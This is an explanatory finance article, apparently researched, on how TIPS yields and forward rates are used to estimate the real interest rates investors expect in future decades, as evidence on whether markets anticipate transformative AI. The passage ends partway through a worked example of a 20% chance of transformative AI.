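# How bond yields are used to measure expected future real interest rates

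## What is an expected real short rate, and why does the AI debate need one?

A real interest rate is the return on a loan after allowing for inflation. If someone lends $100 for a year at 4.5% while prices rise by 2%, the $104.50 they get back buys about 2.5% more than the original $100 did. Pension funds, finance ministries and central banks have reason to care what real interest rates will be in ten or thirty years. Nobody can observe those future rates, so economists infer the rates investors seem to expect from today's prices of government bonds, some of which won't be repaid until the 2050s.

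Central bankers have long used such estimates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study r* ("r-star"), the real rate on short, safe loans once temporary shocks to the economy have passed. They measure it as the average rate that investors expect from five to ten years ahead. Since 2023, economists have also used this kind of estimate in a debate about AI. Some reason that if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that would sharply raise economic growth or threaten human survival, long-term real interest rates would be high. Testing this requires estimating what real rates investors expect, and for which years.

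### From a bond's price to a real yield

A bond is a tradable claim on fixed payments at fixed dates. The simplest kind, a zero-coupon bond, makes a single payment when it matures. Suppose the US government will pay $100 in ten years, and an investor buys that claim today for $78.12. The investor's money grows at 2.5% a year, because 78.12 × 1.025¹⁰ = 100. This annual return is the bond's yield. For a bond that pays one unit after *h* years and costs *V* today, Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write the yield as *V*^(−1/*h*) − 1. Because the payment is fixed, price and yield move in opposite directions. If buyers bid the price up to $82.03, the yield falls to 2%.

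An ordinary Treasury bond pays a fixed number of dollars, so its yield is nominal, and part of that yield only compensates buyers for the inflation they expect. In 1997 the US Treasury began selling Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. If prices double over the life of a TIPS with a principal of $1,000, the Treasury repays $2,000 at maturity. The yield on a TIPS is therefore a real yield, which measures the return in terms of the goods it can buy.

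The alternative is to subtract an inflation forecast from a nominal yield, but the forecast can be badly off. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example from September 2023. US inflation over the previous year had been 3.7%, but professional forecasters in a standard survey expected 2.7%. Projecting the past year's inflation forward would have put an error of one percentage point into the estimated real rate.

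The short rate is the interest rate on a very short, safe loan, perhaps one lasting a night or a month. The real short rate is the short rate minus the inflation that people expect over the loan. The *expected* real short rate, which no market quotes, is investors' average forecast of the real short rate at a given future date, such as the rate on a one-month loan made in January 2045.

Long-term bond yields carry information about expected real short rates. Someone with money to lend for thirty years can buy a 30-year TIPS or lend for one month at a time, 360 times in a row. If investors cared only about their average return, both plans would have to offer the same average return, so the 30-year real yield would equal the average real short rate that investors expect over the thirty years. For example, if they expected 2% for twenty years and then 10% for ten, the 30-year real yield would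 be about 4.7%. The 20-year real yield would be only 2%, because a 20-year bond matures before the high rates begin.

### The argument about AI

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the case for looking at real interest rates. People save to spend later, so they have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and none if they expect to be dead. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate has to rise until the two sides match. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin compares this to the price of apples, which also rises when the supply shrinks. On this view, share prices are a worse gauge because extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth might raise their value.

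The formula behind the argument comes from one person's decision about whether to save a little more. Saving one more unit means giving up the pleasure of consuming it today. Next year the saver has 1 + *r* units to consume instead, but values them less for three reasons: impatience, the chance of not being alive, and the fact that an extra unit means less to someone who already has more. The person stops adjusting when the loss today equals the gain next year. With the utility function that economists usually choose, this condition is approximately

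*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is time preference (pure impatience, per year), *δ* is the annual risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *γ* is the curvature of utility. Curvature measures how fast extra consumption loses its value: when consumption rises by 1%, the worth of one more unit falls by about *γ*%. Chow and colleagues put the risk of death inside *ρ*, whereas Andrews and Farboodi give it a term of its own. Readers who compare versions should also know that the letter *σ* stands for curvature in the 2023 post and for its reciprocal in the paper that followed, so that *σg* in the one becomes *g*/*σ* in the other.

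Chow and colleagues' baseline sets time preference at 1% and curvature at 1. With no extinction risk, growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, their benchmark for an economy that AI has transformed, gives 31%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is 8%. These calculations assume that people know the growth rate for certain. Uncertainty about growth makes people save as a precaution, and the November 2023 paper subtracts a further term from the rate to account for this.

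Economists dispute several steps in this reasoning, but both defenders and critics need an estimate of the expected real short rate, the left-hand side of the equation, before they can test it. The estimate must be for the right years, because the formula links growth in a period to the real rate for the same period. If investors expected AI to transform the economy in 2045, the real short rates they expect for about 2045 would be high, but those for 2030 need not be. An interviewer at the Mercatus Center asked Halperin, half seriously, whether the eventual death of the universe should already be raising interest rates. Halperin answered that it should, but only at that maturity.

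### The claim of 2023 and the bonds behind it

The post's empirical claim was that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. The US 30-year real yield was below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year and ended it at 1.6%. In the autumn of 2021, the British government sold a 50-year indexed bond at a real yield of −2.4%, a rate at which savings lose about 70% of their purchasing power over fifty years. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years, or investors were badly underestimating it and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that real rates would rise.

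Those yields are now out of date. Halperin told the Mercatus Center at the end of March 2026 that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thought this was well within the normal range, and far from what it would be if investors shared the expectations about AI that are common in San Francisco.

The statistical evidence for the argument comes from bonds with shorter maturities than those in the headline claim. To show that high real rates go with high later growth, Chow and colleagues used indexed yields at 10, 15 and 20 years for the United States (from 1999) and Britain (from the mid-1980s). For Australia, Canada and ten other countries, they used only 10-year indexed bonds. They also calculated 10-year real rates for 89 countries from nominal yields and surveys of expected inflation. They left out British 25-year yields, which begin in 1998, because each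 yield must be compared with the following 25 years of growth, and too little data had accumulated.

The paper now has a new title, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, and a version dated June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi describe the newer version's cross-country evidence as concerning medium-term real rates. Those rates are a sensible place to look for a link between rates and growth because data are available for them. But measuring what investors expect for the 2040s and 2050s requires longer bonds, for which the historical record is much less informative.

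### What a long TIPS yield contains

Investors care about more than their average return, and so a real yield is not simply an average of expected real short rates. In words, the relation is:

> Long TIPS yield = average expected real short rate over the bond's life + real term premium + liquidity premium − convexity effect − convenience yield

The AI argument concerns only the average expected real short rate. Everything else on the right-hand side is in the way.

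The real term premium is the extra return that investors require for the risk that real rates will change while they hold the bond. A 30-year zero-coupon bond with a yield of 2% loses about a quarter of its price if the yield rises to 3%. An investor who may need to sell early wants a higher return for bearing that risk. A pension fund that owes inflation-linked pensions in thirty years may see the same bond as the safest asset it can own, and accept a lower return. The premium can therefore be positive or negative, depending on who buys the bond.

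The convexity effect arises because bond prices rise more when yields fall than they drop when yields rise by the same amount. If the yield on that bond falls from 2% to 1%, its price rises by 34%, but if the yield rises to 3%, its price falls by only 25%. Uncertainty about future rates therefore benefits the holder on average. Buyers pay more for the bond as a result, which pushes its yield below the average forecast of future rates. The effect is small for short bonds and grows with maturity.

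The liquidity premium and the convenience yield both reflect how useful a bond is apart from its payments. TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries, so buyers want some extra yield. Banks and funds give up some return to hold government debt in general because it is safe and easy to pledge. Papers use these terms differently. Chow and colleagues describe the poor liquidity of TIPS as a negative convenience yield, so adding up estimates from several sources can count the same effect twice.

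They also mention a smaller complication, which is that the Treasury pays back at least the original principal of a TIPS at maturity, even if consumer prices have fallen over the bond's life. This deflation floor is worth little while investors expect prices to rise. It would be worth more if investors expected AI to push the price level in thirty years below today's, and the usual yield calculation would then understate the real return.

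The equation above is an identity, so it holds for any split of the yield between expected real short rates and premiums. Bond prices give the left-hand side, but no market quotes any of the terms on the right. A yield of 2.75% is equally consistent with an average expected real short rate of 2.5% and net premiums of 0.25 percentage points, or a rate of 1.5% and net premiums of 1.25 points. In the formula with curvature of 1, the difference between those two rates corresponds to a full percentage point of expected growth in every year for three decades.

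Chow and colleagues know about most of these wedges, judge them "plausibly not too large", and use yields without correcting for them. That is defensible for their main purpose, because a constant premium would shift every yield by the same amount and not change the correlation between yields and later growth. It is harder to defend for estimating the rate investors expect in 2045, because the estimate would include the whole premium.

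Christensen and Rudebusch call real yields a first approximation to expected rates, but warn that term and liquidity premiums also vary over time, which greatly complicates the use of these yields. Their estimates, from four statistical models that try to remove such premiums, put the average real short rate expected five to ten years ahead only about one percentage point above its 2020–21 low. The 30-year real yield, meanwhile, has risen from below zero to 2.75%. These figures cover different horizons and somewhat different dates, so we can't subtract one from the other. Still, it seems quite possible that a good part of the rise in long real yields has little to do with the rates investors expect.

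How much this matters depends on the kind of growth one is trying to detect. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that growth of 30%, or even 10%, would raise interest rates so much that nobody could miss it, but that growth of 5% would be hard to infer from them. Growth is also harder to detect when investors expect it further in the future. If they expected a real short rate of 2% for twenty-five years and then 10% for five, the 30-year yield would be only 1.3 points higher than if they expected 2% throughout. A change in the term premium alone could move the yield by that much.

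## How do today's bond prices imply a rate for a future decade?

At the end of 2026, a 30-year real yield combines the rates for every year until 2056 into one number, so it is little help for measuring rates in the 2040s alone. Comparing two maturities isolates a later period. A 20-year bond and a 30-year bond cover the same first twenty years, so any difference in their yields must come from the ten years that only the longer bond covers. The interest rate that today's prices imply for those ten years is called a forward rate.

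### Subtracting one yield from another

In an invented example, real zero-coupon yields are 2.5% at 10 years, 2.8% at 20 and 3.0% at 30. They are continuously compounded, meaning that interest earns further interest at every instant instead of once a year, so 3% comes to 3.05% over a year. With continuous compounding, the rates for successive years can be added. Twenty years at 2.8% make 56 points of accumulated interest, and thirty years at 3.0% make 90. The last ten years must account for the other 34 points, or 3.4% a year. For years 10 to 20, the same subtraction gives 56 − 25 = 31 points, or 3.1% a year.

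If *y*(*m*) and *y*(*n*) are the yields at a shorter and a longer maturity, the forward rate for the years between them is

*f*(*m*, *n*) = [*n* × *y*(*n*) − *m* × *y*(*m*)] / (*n* − *m*)

Trading costs aside, the forward rate from this formula is a rate at which an investor can arrange today to lend from 2046 to 2056. At the yields above, a bond that pays 100 units of purchasing power in twenty years costs 57.12, and one that pays 100 in thirty years costs 40.66. The investor borrows a 20-year bond, sells it for 57.12 and spends all the money on 30-year bonds. The investor then pays 100 in year 20 to settle the borrowed bond and receives 140.49 in year 30, which is what 100 grows to in ten years at 3.4%.

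Forward rates also show changes in rates that a long bond's yield averages out. In the earlier example of 2% for twenty years and then 10% for ten, the 30-year yield was about 4.7%, but the forward rate for the last ten years would be 10%.

Economists often shrink the future period to an instant. The forward rate at maturity *n* is then the yield at *n* plus *n* times the slope of the yield curve there. Suppose the 25-year yield is 3% and yields around that maturity rise by one basis point per year of maturity. The forward rate is then 3.25%, even though the curve looks flat on a chart.

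### How small errors grow

The subtraction removes the years that two bonds share, but it multiplies the errors in both yields. For years 20 to 30, the forward rate is three times the 30-year yield minus twice the 20-year yield. Measuring the 20-year yield 10 basis points too low, at 2.7%, and the 30-year yield 10 basis points too high, at 3.1%, gives a forward rate of 3.9% instead of 3.4%. With curvature of 1, that error raises the estimate of expected growth by half a percentage point a year.

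| Future period | Forward rate | Error if the yields are 10 basis points off in opposite directions | Error if both are 10 basis points off in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 5 to 10 | 2 × 10-year − 5-year | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Years 10 to 20 | 2 × 20-year − 10-year | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Years 20 to 30 | 3 × 30-year − 2 × 20-year | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Years 25 to 30 | 6 × 30-year − 5 × 25-year | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
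| Year 30 alone | 30 × 30-year − 29 × 29-year | 5.9 points | 0.1 points |

The first row is the period that Christensen and Rudebusch use for r*. As the last row shows, the rate for a narrow window, such as 2056 alone, is mostly noise, so anyone who wants to date the arrival of transformative AI from bond prices has to accept wide windows.

An error that affects all long TIPS equally distorts the forward rate only a little, but an unusual price for one bond distorts it a lot. Premiums in yields work the same way. If they add 0.3 percentage points to the 20-year yield and 0.5 to the 30-year yield, they add 0.9 points to the forward rate for years 20 to 30.

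### From coupon bonds to a zero-coupon curve

The formula uses zero-coupon yields, but TIPS pay interest twice a year. A 30-year TIPS is a bundle of 60 interest payments and a final repayment of principal, and its market price is only their combined value. To work out what each payment is worth, economists assume that forward rates follow a smooth curve and look for the curve that best fits the prices of all the bonds.

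The standard curves for the United States come from Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright, who covered ordinary Treasuries in 2007 and TIPS in 2008. They assume that the forward rate at maturity *n* has the form

*f*(*n*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁e^(−*n*/*τ*₁) + *β*₂(*n*/*τ*₁)e^(−*n*/*τ*₁) + *β*₃(*n*/*τ*₂)e^(−*n*/*τ*₂)

This curve, called the Svensson curve, has six adjustable numbers. They set the level that forward rates approach at very long maturities (*β*₀), the starting point, and the size and position of two humps. Any choice of the six numbers gives the present value of a payment at any future date, and so a predicted price for every bond. A computer searches for the six numbers that bring predicted prices closest to actual ones. Small changes in yield move the prices of long bonds a lot, so it gives less weight to pricing errors on bonds whose prices are more sensitive to yields.

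For the ordinary Treasury curve, Gürkaynak and colleagues leave out the two most recent issues at each maturity, because traders often pay extra for them. They keep new TIPS in the TIPS curve because they found no such premium on them. For years before 2004, they drop the second hump from the TIPS curve, since there were too few long TIPS to locate it. The fit to coupon-bond yields is good, with typical errors of only a few basis points even among the shortest and longest bonds, where errors are largest. But this fit is weaker evidence about a 30-year zero-coupon yield, which depends entirely on the value of one distant payment.

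Their results also show that yields and forward rates can behave very differently. When the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2004, the five-year real yield rose, as one would expect, but the real forward rate ten years ahead fell during that year and stayed low through 2006. On 1 June 2005, the zero-coupon curve sloped upwards, then flattened and turned down at long maturities. Forward rates turned down earlier and much more sharply, most likely because of convexity, which would leave them below the average forecast at the maturities that matter for the AI debate.

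The Federal Reserve updates the TIPS curve weekly, according to the web page for Gürkaynak and colleagues' paper, but publishes yields only for maturities of 2 to 20 years. The lower limit exists because TIPS pay for inflation with a delay, which makes the prices of bonds close to maturity erratic. Gürkaynak and colleagues drop any TIPS with less than 18 months left. The upper limit suits the bonds that existed when they wrote, since the Treasury had stopped selling 30-year TIPS in 2001 and the last of the 24 issues then outstanding was due in 2032. Sales resumed in 2010, so some bonds now have more than 20 years left. Anyone can calculate a 30-year yield because the formula's six fitted numbers are public, but the published yields reach only to 2046.

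### The Treasury's own curve

Most people get 30-year real yields from the U.S. Treasury, which publishes a curve of par yields every working day. A par yield is the interest rate a coupon bond would need to pay for its price to equal its face value. The Treasury takes quoted prices for the most recently auctioned TIPS, joins them with a smooth curve, and reads off values at 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 years (*Daily Treasury Rates*, 2026).

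The forward-rate formula requires zero-coupon yields, not par yields. A coupon bond pays part of its return early, so when the curve slopes upwards its yield is lower than that of a zero-coupon bond with the same maturity. In the invented example, if the forward rate is constant within each decade, the 20-year par yield is about 2.76% and the 30-year par yield about 2.91%. Putting these into the formula gives roughly 3.2% for years 20 to 30, but the correct rate is 3.4%. Applying the formula to official par yields therefore gives too low a forward rate when the curve slopes upwards.

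The official 20-year real yield is also partly a product of the Treasury's method. The Treasury replaced 20-year TIPS with 30-year ones after November 2009, and since December 2008 its curve has used only the latest issues. It therefore has to estimate the 20-year yield by interpolating between the newest 10-year and 30-year bonds. Calculating the forward rate for years 20 to 30 doubles that yield, along with any error in it. The Federal Reserve's curve is more reliable at 20 years because it uses older bonds too. But combining its 20-year yield with the Treasury's 30-year yield mixes two methods, and their errors won't necessarily cancel.

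### The price index inside a TIPS

The Treasury adjusts a TIPS by multiplying its principal by the ratio of two numbers: the reference price index on the payment date and the reference index on the issue date. Both come from the consumer price index (CPI), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes about two weeks after each month ends. Today's reference index therefore has to rest on older prices. It starts each month at the CPI from three months earlier and moves day by day towards the CPI from two months earlier. On day *d* of a month with *D* days,

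reference index = CPI three months ago + [(*d* − 1)/*D*] × (CPI two months ago − CPI three months ago)

For 31 January 2026, the two CPI inputs are 325.604 for October 2025 and 324.122 for November. The formula gives 325.604 − (30/31) × 1.482 = 324.170, the value listed in the U.S. Treasury's *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for January 2026* (2025).

Because of this lag, a TIPS buyer is compensated for inflation in the two or three months before the purchase but not in the last two or three months before maturity. These effects cancel out when inflation is steady, but not when consumer prices have just jumped. The resulting changes in a TIPS's price affect its yield more when it is close to maturity. By a rule of thumb from NISA, an investment adviser, a 0.1% rise in price lowers the yield by about one basis point if the TIPS has ten years left, and by about ten basis points if it has one.

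A 0.1% error in the price of a 20-year or 30-year zero-coupon bond shifts the forward rate for years 20 to 30 by one basis point, because the error is spread over ten years. The lag therefore seriously distorts estimates of rates in 2027 but barely affects those for the 2040s.

Seasonal price patterns also matter mainly for short bonds. The Treasury indexes TIPS to the CPI without seasonal adjustment, which tends to rise faster in the first half of the year. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that TIPS maturing in April tend to have higher yields than those maturing in January. An April repayment depends on prices in January and February, when the index is seasonally low, so buyers pay less for the bond. The difference is negligible over twenty or thirty years, and the fitted curve smooths out most of it.

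The Treasury estimated the October 2025 figure used above because the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no prices that month during a 43-day government shutdown, and for the first time no monthly CPI was published. Under the rules for TIPS, the Treasury fills such a gap by assuming that the index kept growing at the average monthly pace of the last available 12-month change. In September the CPI stood at 324.800, about 3% higher than a year earlier. Applying the twelfth root of that growth raises the index by 0.248%, the figure given in Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025), to 325.604. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025) announced the number on 26 November and ruled out any later correction, even if an actual October figure appeared.

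The substitute was probably too high. The Bureau's November index was 324.122, lower even than September's. As a result, the reference index fell by 0.44% between 1 and 31 January 2026, and the indexed principal of every TIPS fell with it. If the true October figure was halfway between September's and November's, the substitute overstated it by about 0.35%. NISA's *TIPS Fallback Plan for First Ever Missed CPI Report* predicted no effect on any maturing bond, but it also mentions two TIPS due in January, and the October substitute had a weight of 17/31 in the reference index for 15 January.

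Inflation swaps are contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays actual inflation. They follow different rules and used 325.174 for October. The Dallas Express reported that this widened the gap between short-dated TIPS and related derivatives.

The substitute hardly affected long TIPS. From February 2026 the reference index again depended entirely on measured prices, so the substitute had no bearing on what a bond will repay in 2046 or 2056. But if the CPI overstated inflation by 0.3 percentage points every year, the real return on TIPS would be 0.3 points higher than their quoted yields, and forward rates for every decade would be too low by the same amount.

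### The guarantee against deflation

The deflation floor on a TIPS guarantees only the original principal, so interest payments can still shrink. Buyers pay for the floor, which raises the bond's price and lowers its quoted yield.

The guarantee's value depends on the bond's age. In late January 2026, the reference index for three of the older TIPS in the U.S. Treasury's table was between 1.83 and 2.01 times its level when they were issued. Consumer prices would have to fall by 45% to 50% before the guarantee on those bonds paid anything. On a new TIPS, the guarantee pays if consumer prices are lower at maturity than at issue.

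Economists can value the guarantee by comparing an old TIPS with a new one that matures at about the same time. *Pricing Deflation Risk with U.S. Treasury Yields* (Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch, 2012) compares a ten-year TIPS due in July 2013 with a newly issued five-year TIPS due in April 2013. The paper also builds a statistical model of nominal and real yields, in which uncertainty varies over time, and uses it to calculate the yields that new and old five-year TIPS should have. In 2008, before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the guarantee was worth 6.8 basis points of yield. At the height of the crisis late that year, it was worth 89.1 basis points. It averaged 41 in 2009 and 19.5 in 2010.

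Other models give much lower values. Grishchenko, Vanden and Zhang (2013), in *The Informational Content of the Embedded Deflation Option in TIPS*, also found that the guarantee gained value when people feared deflation, but their peak estimate, for December 2008, was about 45 basis points of the bond's face value. Christensen and colleagues convert this to about 10 basis points of yield on a five-year bond, roughly a ninth of their own peak. The model used by Christensen and colleagues tracks the yield gap between the two 2013 bonds closely, which favours their higher estimate. Its typical error in 2009 was 9.5 basis points, against 28.7 for a version that holds uncertainty constant. However, poor trading conditions also affected the gap, especially during the crisis, so it doesn't measure the guarantee alone.

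All these estimates are for five-year bonds. In ordinary times the guarantee is probably worth much less on a 30-year TIPS, since it pays only if consumer prices are lower after three decades than at the start. But the Treasury's curve relies on the newest bonds, where the guarantee is worth most. If it added 2% to the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond and nothing to the price of a 20-year one, the forward rate for years 20 to 30 would be 0.2 percentage points too low.

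### Could AI-driven deflation hide high real rates?

This guarantee underlies an objection to using TIPS in the AI debate. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' January 2023 post, *AGI and the EMH*, suggested that investors might expect AI to cut production costs so much that prices collapse. Suppose they expected prices to fall by 2% a year for thirty years. A new 30-year zero-coupon TIPS would still repay its original principal, and the purchasing power of each dollar would have grown by about 2% a year. If the quoted real yield were 1%, the holder would earn about 3% a year in real terms. TIPS yields could therefore be low even if investors expected high real rates.

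Halperin found this comment interesting but said he would bet against it, because central banks dislike deflation and have had some success in keeping inflation stable. He said the prices of long-term inflation swaps or options would show whether investors expected deflation, and wondered whether bonds in Britain, Canada and Australia had the same guarantee.

A separate exchange under the post, *What effect do you think an AI boom would have on inflation?*, adds to the argument about central banks. Over periods longer than a year, inflation should roughly equal growth in the money supply minus real economic growth. If AI made the economy grow by 30% a year, the Federal Reserve could prevent deflation by expanding the money supply just as fast. The reply conceded that the short run could be strange. Economists at the New York Fed doubt that AI must lower prices even in the short run. They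 argue in Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog, that AI lowers inflation only if it raises productivity faster than it raises adoption costs, and that reorganisation and new data infrastructure can raise costs for a while.

The size of the deflation required also counts against the objection. For a 30-year bond with a quoted yield of 2% to have an expected real return of 10% a year, investors would have to expect prices to fall by 8% a year and end up about 91% lower. If they were sure of that, a new TIPS would repay the same principal as an ordinary Treasury, and the gap between the two bonds' yields would almost disappear. A small chance of severe deflation is more plausible, but the quoted yield would then understate the expected real return by much less.

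Another commenter answered Halperin's question about Britain by saying that the government's indexed bonds there have no such guarantee. Their payments fall with prices, with no floor, so deflation can't make the real return differ from the quoted yield. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the British 50-year bond sold at a yield of −2.4% in 2021.

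## Why is a forward rate not a forecast?

The forward rate for 2050 differs from the real short rate that investors expect in 2050 because it also reflects the real term premium and the convexity effect. This would be true even if indexed bonds of every maturity traded easily, at exact prices and with no deflation floor.

### The expectations hypothesis

The expectations hypothesis is the view that forward rates are forecasts. Gürkaynak and Wright (2010), in *Macroeconomics and the Term Structure*, describe a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, investors care only about average returns, so the forward rate for any date equals the short rate they expect on that date. The weak version adds a premium that can differ between maturities but stays constant over time.

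The weak version would be enough for most purposes. If the forward rate for 2050 were always half a percentage point above the forecast, subtracting half a point would give the forecast, and any change in the forward rate would reflect an equal change in the forecast.

Bond yields often move in ways that are hard to reconcile with either version. After the Federal Reserve began raising its overnight rate in 2004, distant real forward rates fell, and the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.97% to 4.07% in a year. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, called the behaviour of bond markets a conundrum. In the autumn of 2008, the Fed cut its rate sharply and long-term rates rose.

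Investors might have changed their minds about rates in the distant future. But Gürkaynak and Wright also cite research in which surprisingly strong economic data raised even the forward rate ten years ahead, and such data should be little help in predicting the state of the economy a decade later. A change in expected inflation could explain that rise, but it can't explain why changes in monetary policy have surprisingly strong effects on distant *real* forward rates, as Hanson and Stein (2012) found in *Monetary policy and long-term real rates*. They attribute these effects mainly to the term premium.

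### Where the real term premium comes from

Economists price risk with a stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of a unit of consumption in a given future state, divided by the probability of that state. Suppose next year is equally likely to be bad or good. A claim to one unit of consumption costs 0.54 today if it pays only in a bad year, and 0.44 if it pays only in a good year. The first claim costs more because people value an extra unit more when they have little. Dividing each price by the probability of 0.5 gives a stochastic discount factor of 1.08 in the bad state and 0.88 in the good one.

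The price of any asset is then

*V* = E[*M* × *Y*]

where *Y* is the payoff, *M* is the stochastic discount factor, and E stands for the average over all states. As Andrews and Farboodi note, such a factor exists whenever traders can't make riskless profits, even if people can't insure themselves against every risk. A one-year real bond pays one unit in both states, so it costs 0.54 + 0.44 = 0.98, which is a real rate of 2.04%.

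In a year, a two-year real bond will have one year left, so it will be worth the same as a new one-year bond. Suppose the real short rate will then be 1% in the bad state and 3% in the good one. The two-year bond will then be worth 0.9901 or 0.9709, so today it costs 0.54 × 0.9901 + 0.44 × 0.9709 = 0.9618. The forward rate for the second year is 0.98/0.9618 − 1, or 1.89%, although the average forecast is 2%. If the short rate will instead be 3% in the bad state and 1% in the good one, the average forecast is still 2%, but the forward rate rises to 2.09%.

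If investors valued consumption equally in both states, the forward rate would be 1.99% either way. The real term premium is −0.10 percentage points when rates fall in bad times and +0.10 percentage points when they rise in bad times. The convexity effect accounts for the remaining 0.01 percentage points.

More generally, if *P*(1) and *P*(2) are today's prices of one-year and two-year bonds, and *P*′ is the price of the two-year bond a year from now,

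*P*(2) = *P*(1) × E[*P*′] + Cov(*M*, *P*′)

The covariance is positive if the bond tends to be worth more when consumption is scarce. Such a bond is insurance, so investors pay more for it and accept a negative premium. If the bond tends to lose value when consumption is scarce, the covariance is negative and the premium is positive. The same reasoning applies to each year of a longer bond's life.

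Whether a long real bond is insurance depends on what kind of bad news people fear. In the formula *r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*, real rates rise with expected growth. If people expect a quick recovery from a slump, real rates rise and bonds lose value when their owners are already poor. Fear of such slumps makes the premium positive. But if people come to expect slow growth for decades, real rates fall and long bonds gain value, so investors who mainly fear stagnation will accept a negative premium.

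The weak expectations hypothesis implies that nothing known in advance predicts how much more long-term indexed bonds earn than a short real loan. Pflueger and Viceira (2015) tested this in *Return Predictability in the Treasury Market*, using American ten-year and British twenty-year indexed bonds from 1999 to 2014. After correcting for how easily the bonds trade, they found that the slope of the real yield curve does predict this excess return. Their results also suggest that the premium for real-rate risk can be positive or negative.

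### How uncertainty lowers long forward rates

The convexity effect would exist even if investors didn't care about risk. Suppose the real short rate follows a random walk, so that each year's change is unpredictable, permanent and typically of size *σ*. The interest that accumulates over *T* years is then uncertain. A bond that pays one unit in year *T* costs the average of e^(−accumulated interest). Because this function is curved, the bond costs more than it would if accumulated interest were certain to equal its average. If accumulated interest is normally distributed with variance *v*, the price is higher by a factor of e^(*v*/2).

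For a random walk, *v* grows very fast with maturity. A change in year *s* alters the rate in all the remaining *T* − *s* years, so it adds *σ*²(*T* − *s*)² to the variance. Summing over the years gives *v* = *σ*²*T*³/3. The bond's price is therefore higher by a factor of e^(*σ*²*T*³/6), which lowers its yield by *σ*²*T*²/6. The forward rate falls three times as far, because it reflects only what happens at the end of the bond's life:

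forward rate at *T* = risk-adjusted mean − ½*σ*²*T*²

The risk-adjusted mean averages the possible short rates at *T*, weighting each rate by the price of consumption in its state. In the example with a good and a bad year, the weights are 0.54/0.98 and 0.44/0.98, or about 55% and 45%. This mean equals the expected real short rate plus the real term premium.

If *σ* is half a percentage point, the convexity effect is as follows.

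| Maturity | Reduction in the yield | Reduction in the forward rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.04 points | 0.13 points |
| 20 years | 0.17 points | 0.50 points |
| 30 years | 0.38 points | 1.13 points |

Doubling *σ* to one point would make all these numbers four times as large.

*Decomposing long bond returns* (Carr and Wu, 2021) explains convexity using the return on a single bond. When a bond's yield changes, its owner gains or loses roughly the change times the bond's maturity, and also gains half the squared change times the squared maturity. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond moves by half a percentage point in a typical year, this extra gain is ½ × 30² × 0.005², or 1.1% a year, whichever way the yield moves. The 1.13-point reduction in the forward rate offsets this gain.

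Convexity is why yields typically slope down beyond about 20 years, according to Gürkaynak and Wright. Schaefer and Brown (2001), in *Why long term forward interest rates almost always slope downward*, found that long forward rates also tend to slope down for American and British nominal bonds and for British indexed bonds. They also found that the slope of the American forward curve predicts how volatile long rates will be, as we would expect if volatility causes the slope.

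The random walk assumes that no change in rates ever reverses, and this assumption matters a great deal. Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting the distant future*, used a model in which the real short rate keeps returning to a fixed average. In their model, the yield on an infinitely long bond is

*r*∞ = *m* + *qk*/*α* − *k*²/(2*α*²)

where *m* is the average short rate, *k* the yearly volatility, *α* the speed of return and *q* the price of risk. The middle term is the real term premium and the last is the convexity effect. They estimated the model from three-month bills, ten-year bonds and inflation, with bill rates starting in 1900 for Britain and 1920 for the United States.

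The American volatility in this model is 5.8 points, more than ten times the value in the table above. But half of any change disappears within about 13 months, so the convexity effect is only 0.4 points even at infinite maturity. This estimate is very sensitive to how quickly rates return to their average. With volatility unchanged, the effect runs from 0.15 to 1.3 points over the range of speeds that Farmer and colleagues give. When rates are volatile and persistent, this kind of model can produce absurd results. *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (2013) gives Spain an average short rate of 5.7% and a long-run rate of −6.4%, and cautions against using such figures.

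Carr and Wu give a reason to think that models in which short rates return quickly to their average understate the convexity effect. If short rates did return that quickly, long yields would hardly move, but they are volatile and hard to predict. The volatility of long yields is probably a better guide to the convexity effect than a model of short rates.

*Bond risk premia* (Berardi, Brown and Schaefer, 2021) shows that the difference between two long forward rates, once adjusted for convexity, is close to the difference between their risk premiums. This holds if investors expect about the same short rate at both dates. That assumption is reasonable in ordinary times, because few people have separate forecasts for 2046 and 2056. But we can't make it in the AI debate, where the question is whether investors expect different rates in different decades.

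### A 20% chance of transformative AI

The random walk spreads uncertainty evenly around the average, but investors thinking about AI may have two very different futures in mind. Suppose there are no risk premiums and, at the end of 2026, investors know what real short rates will be for the next 15 years. They see a 20% chance that AI will have transformed the economy by 2042 and the rate will be 12% from then on, and an 80% chance that it will be 1.5% from then on. Their average forecast for every year from 2042 is 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 3.6%.

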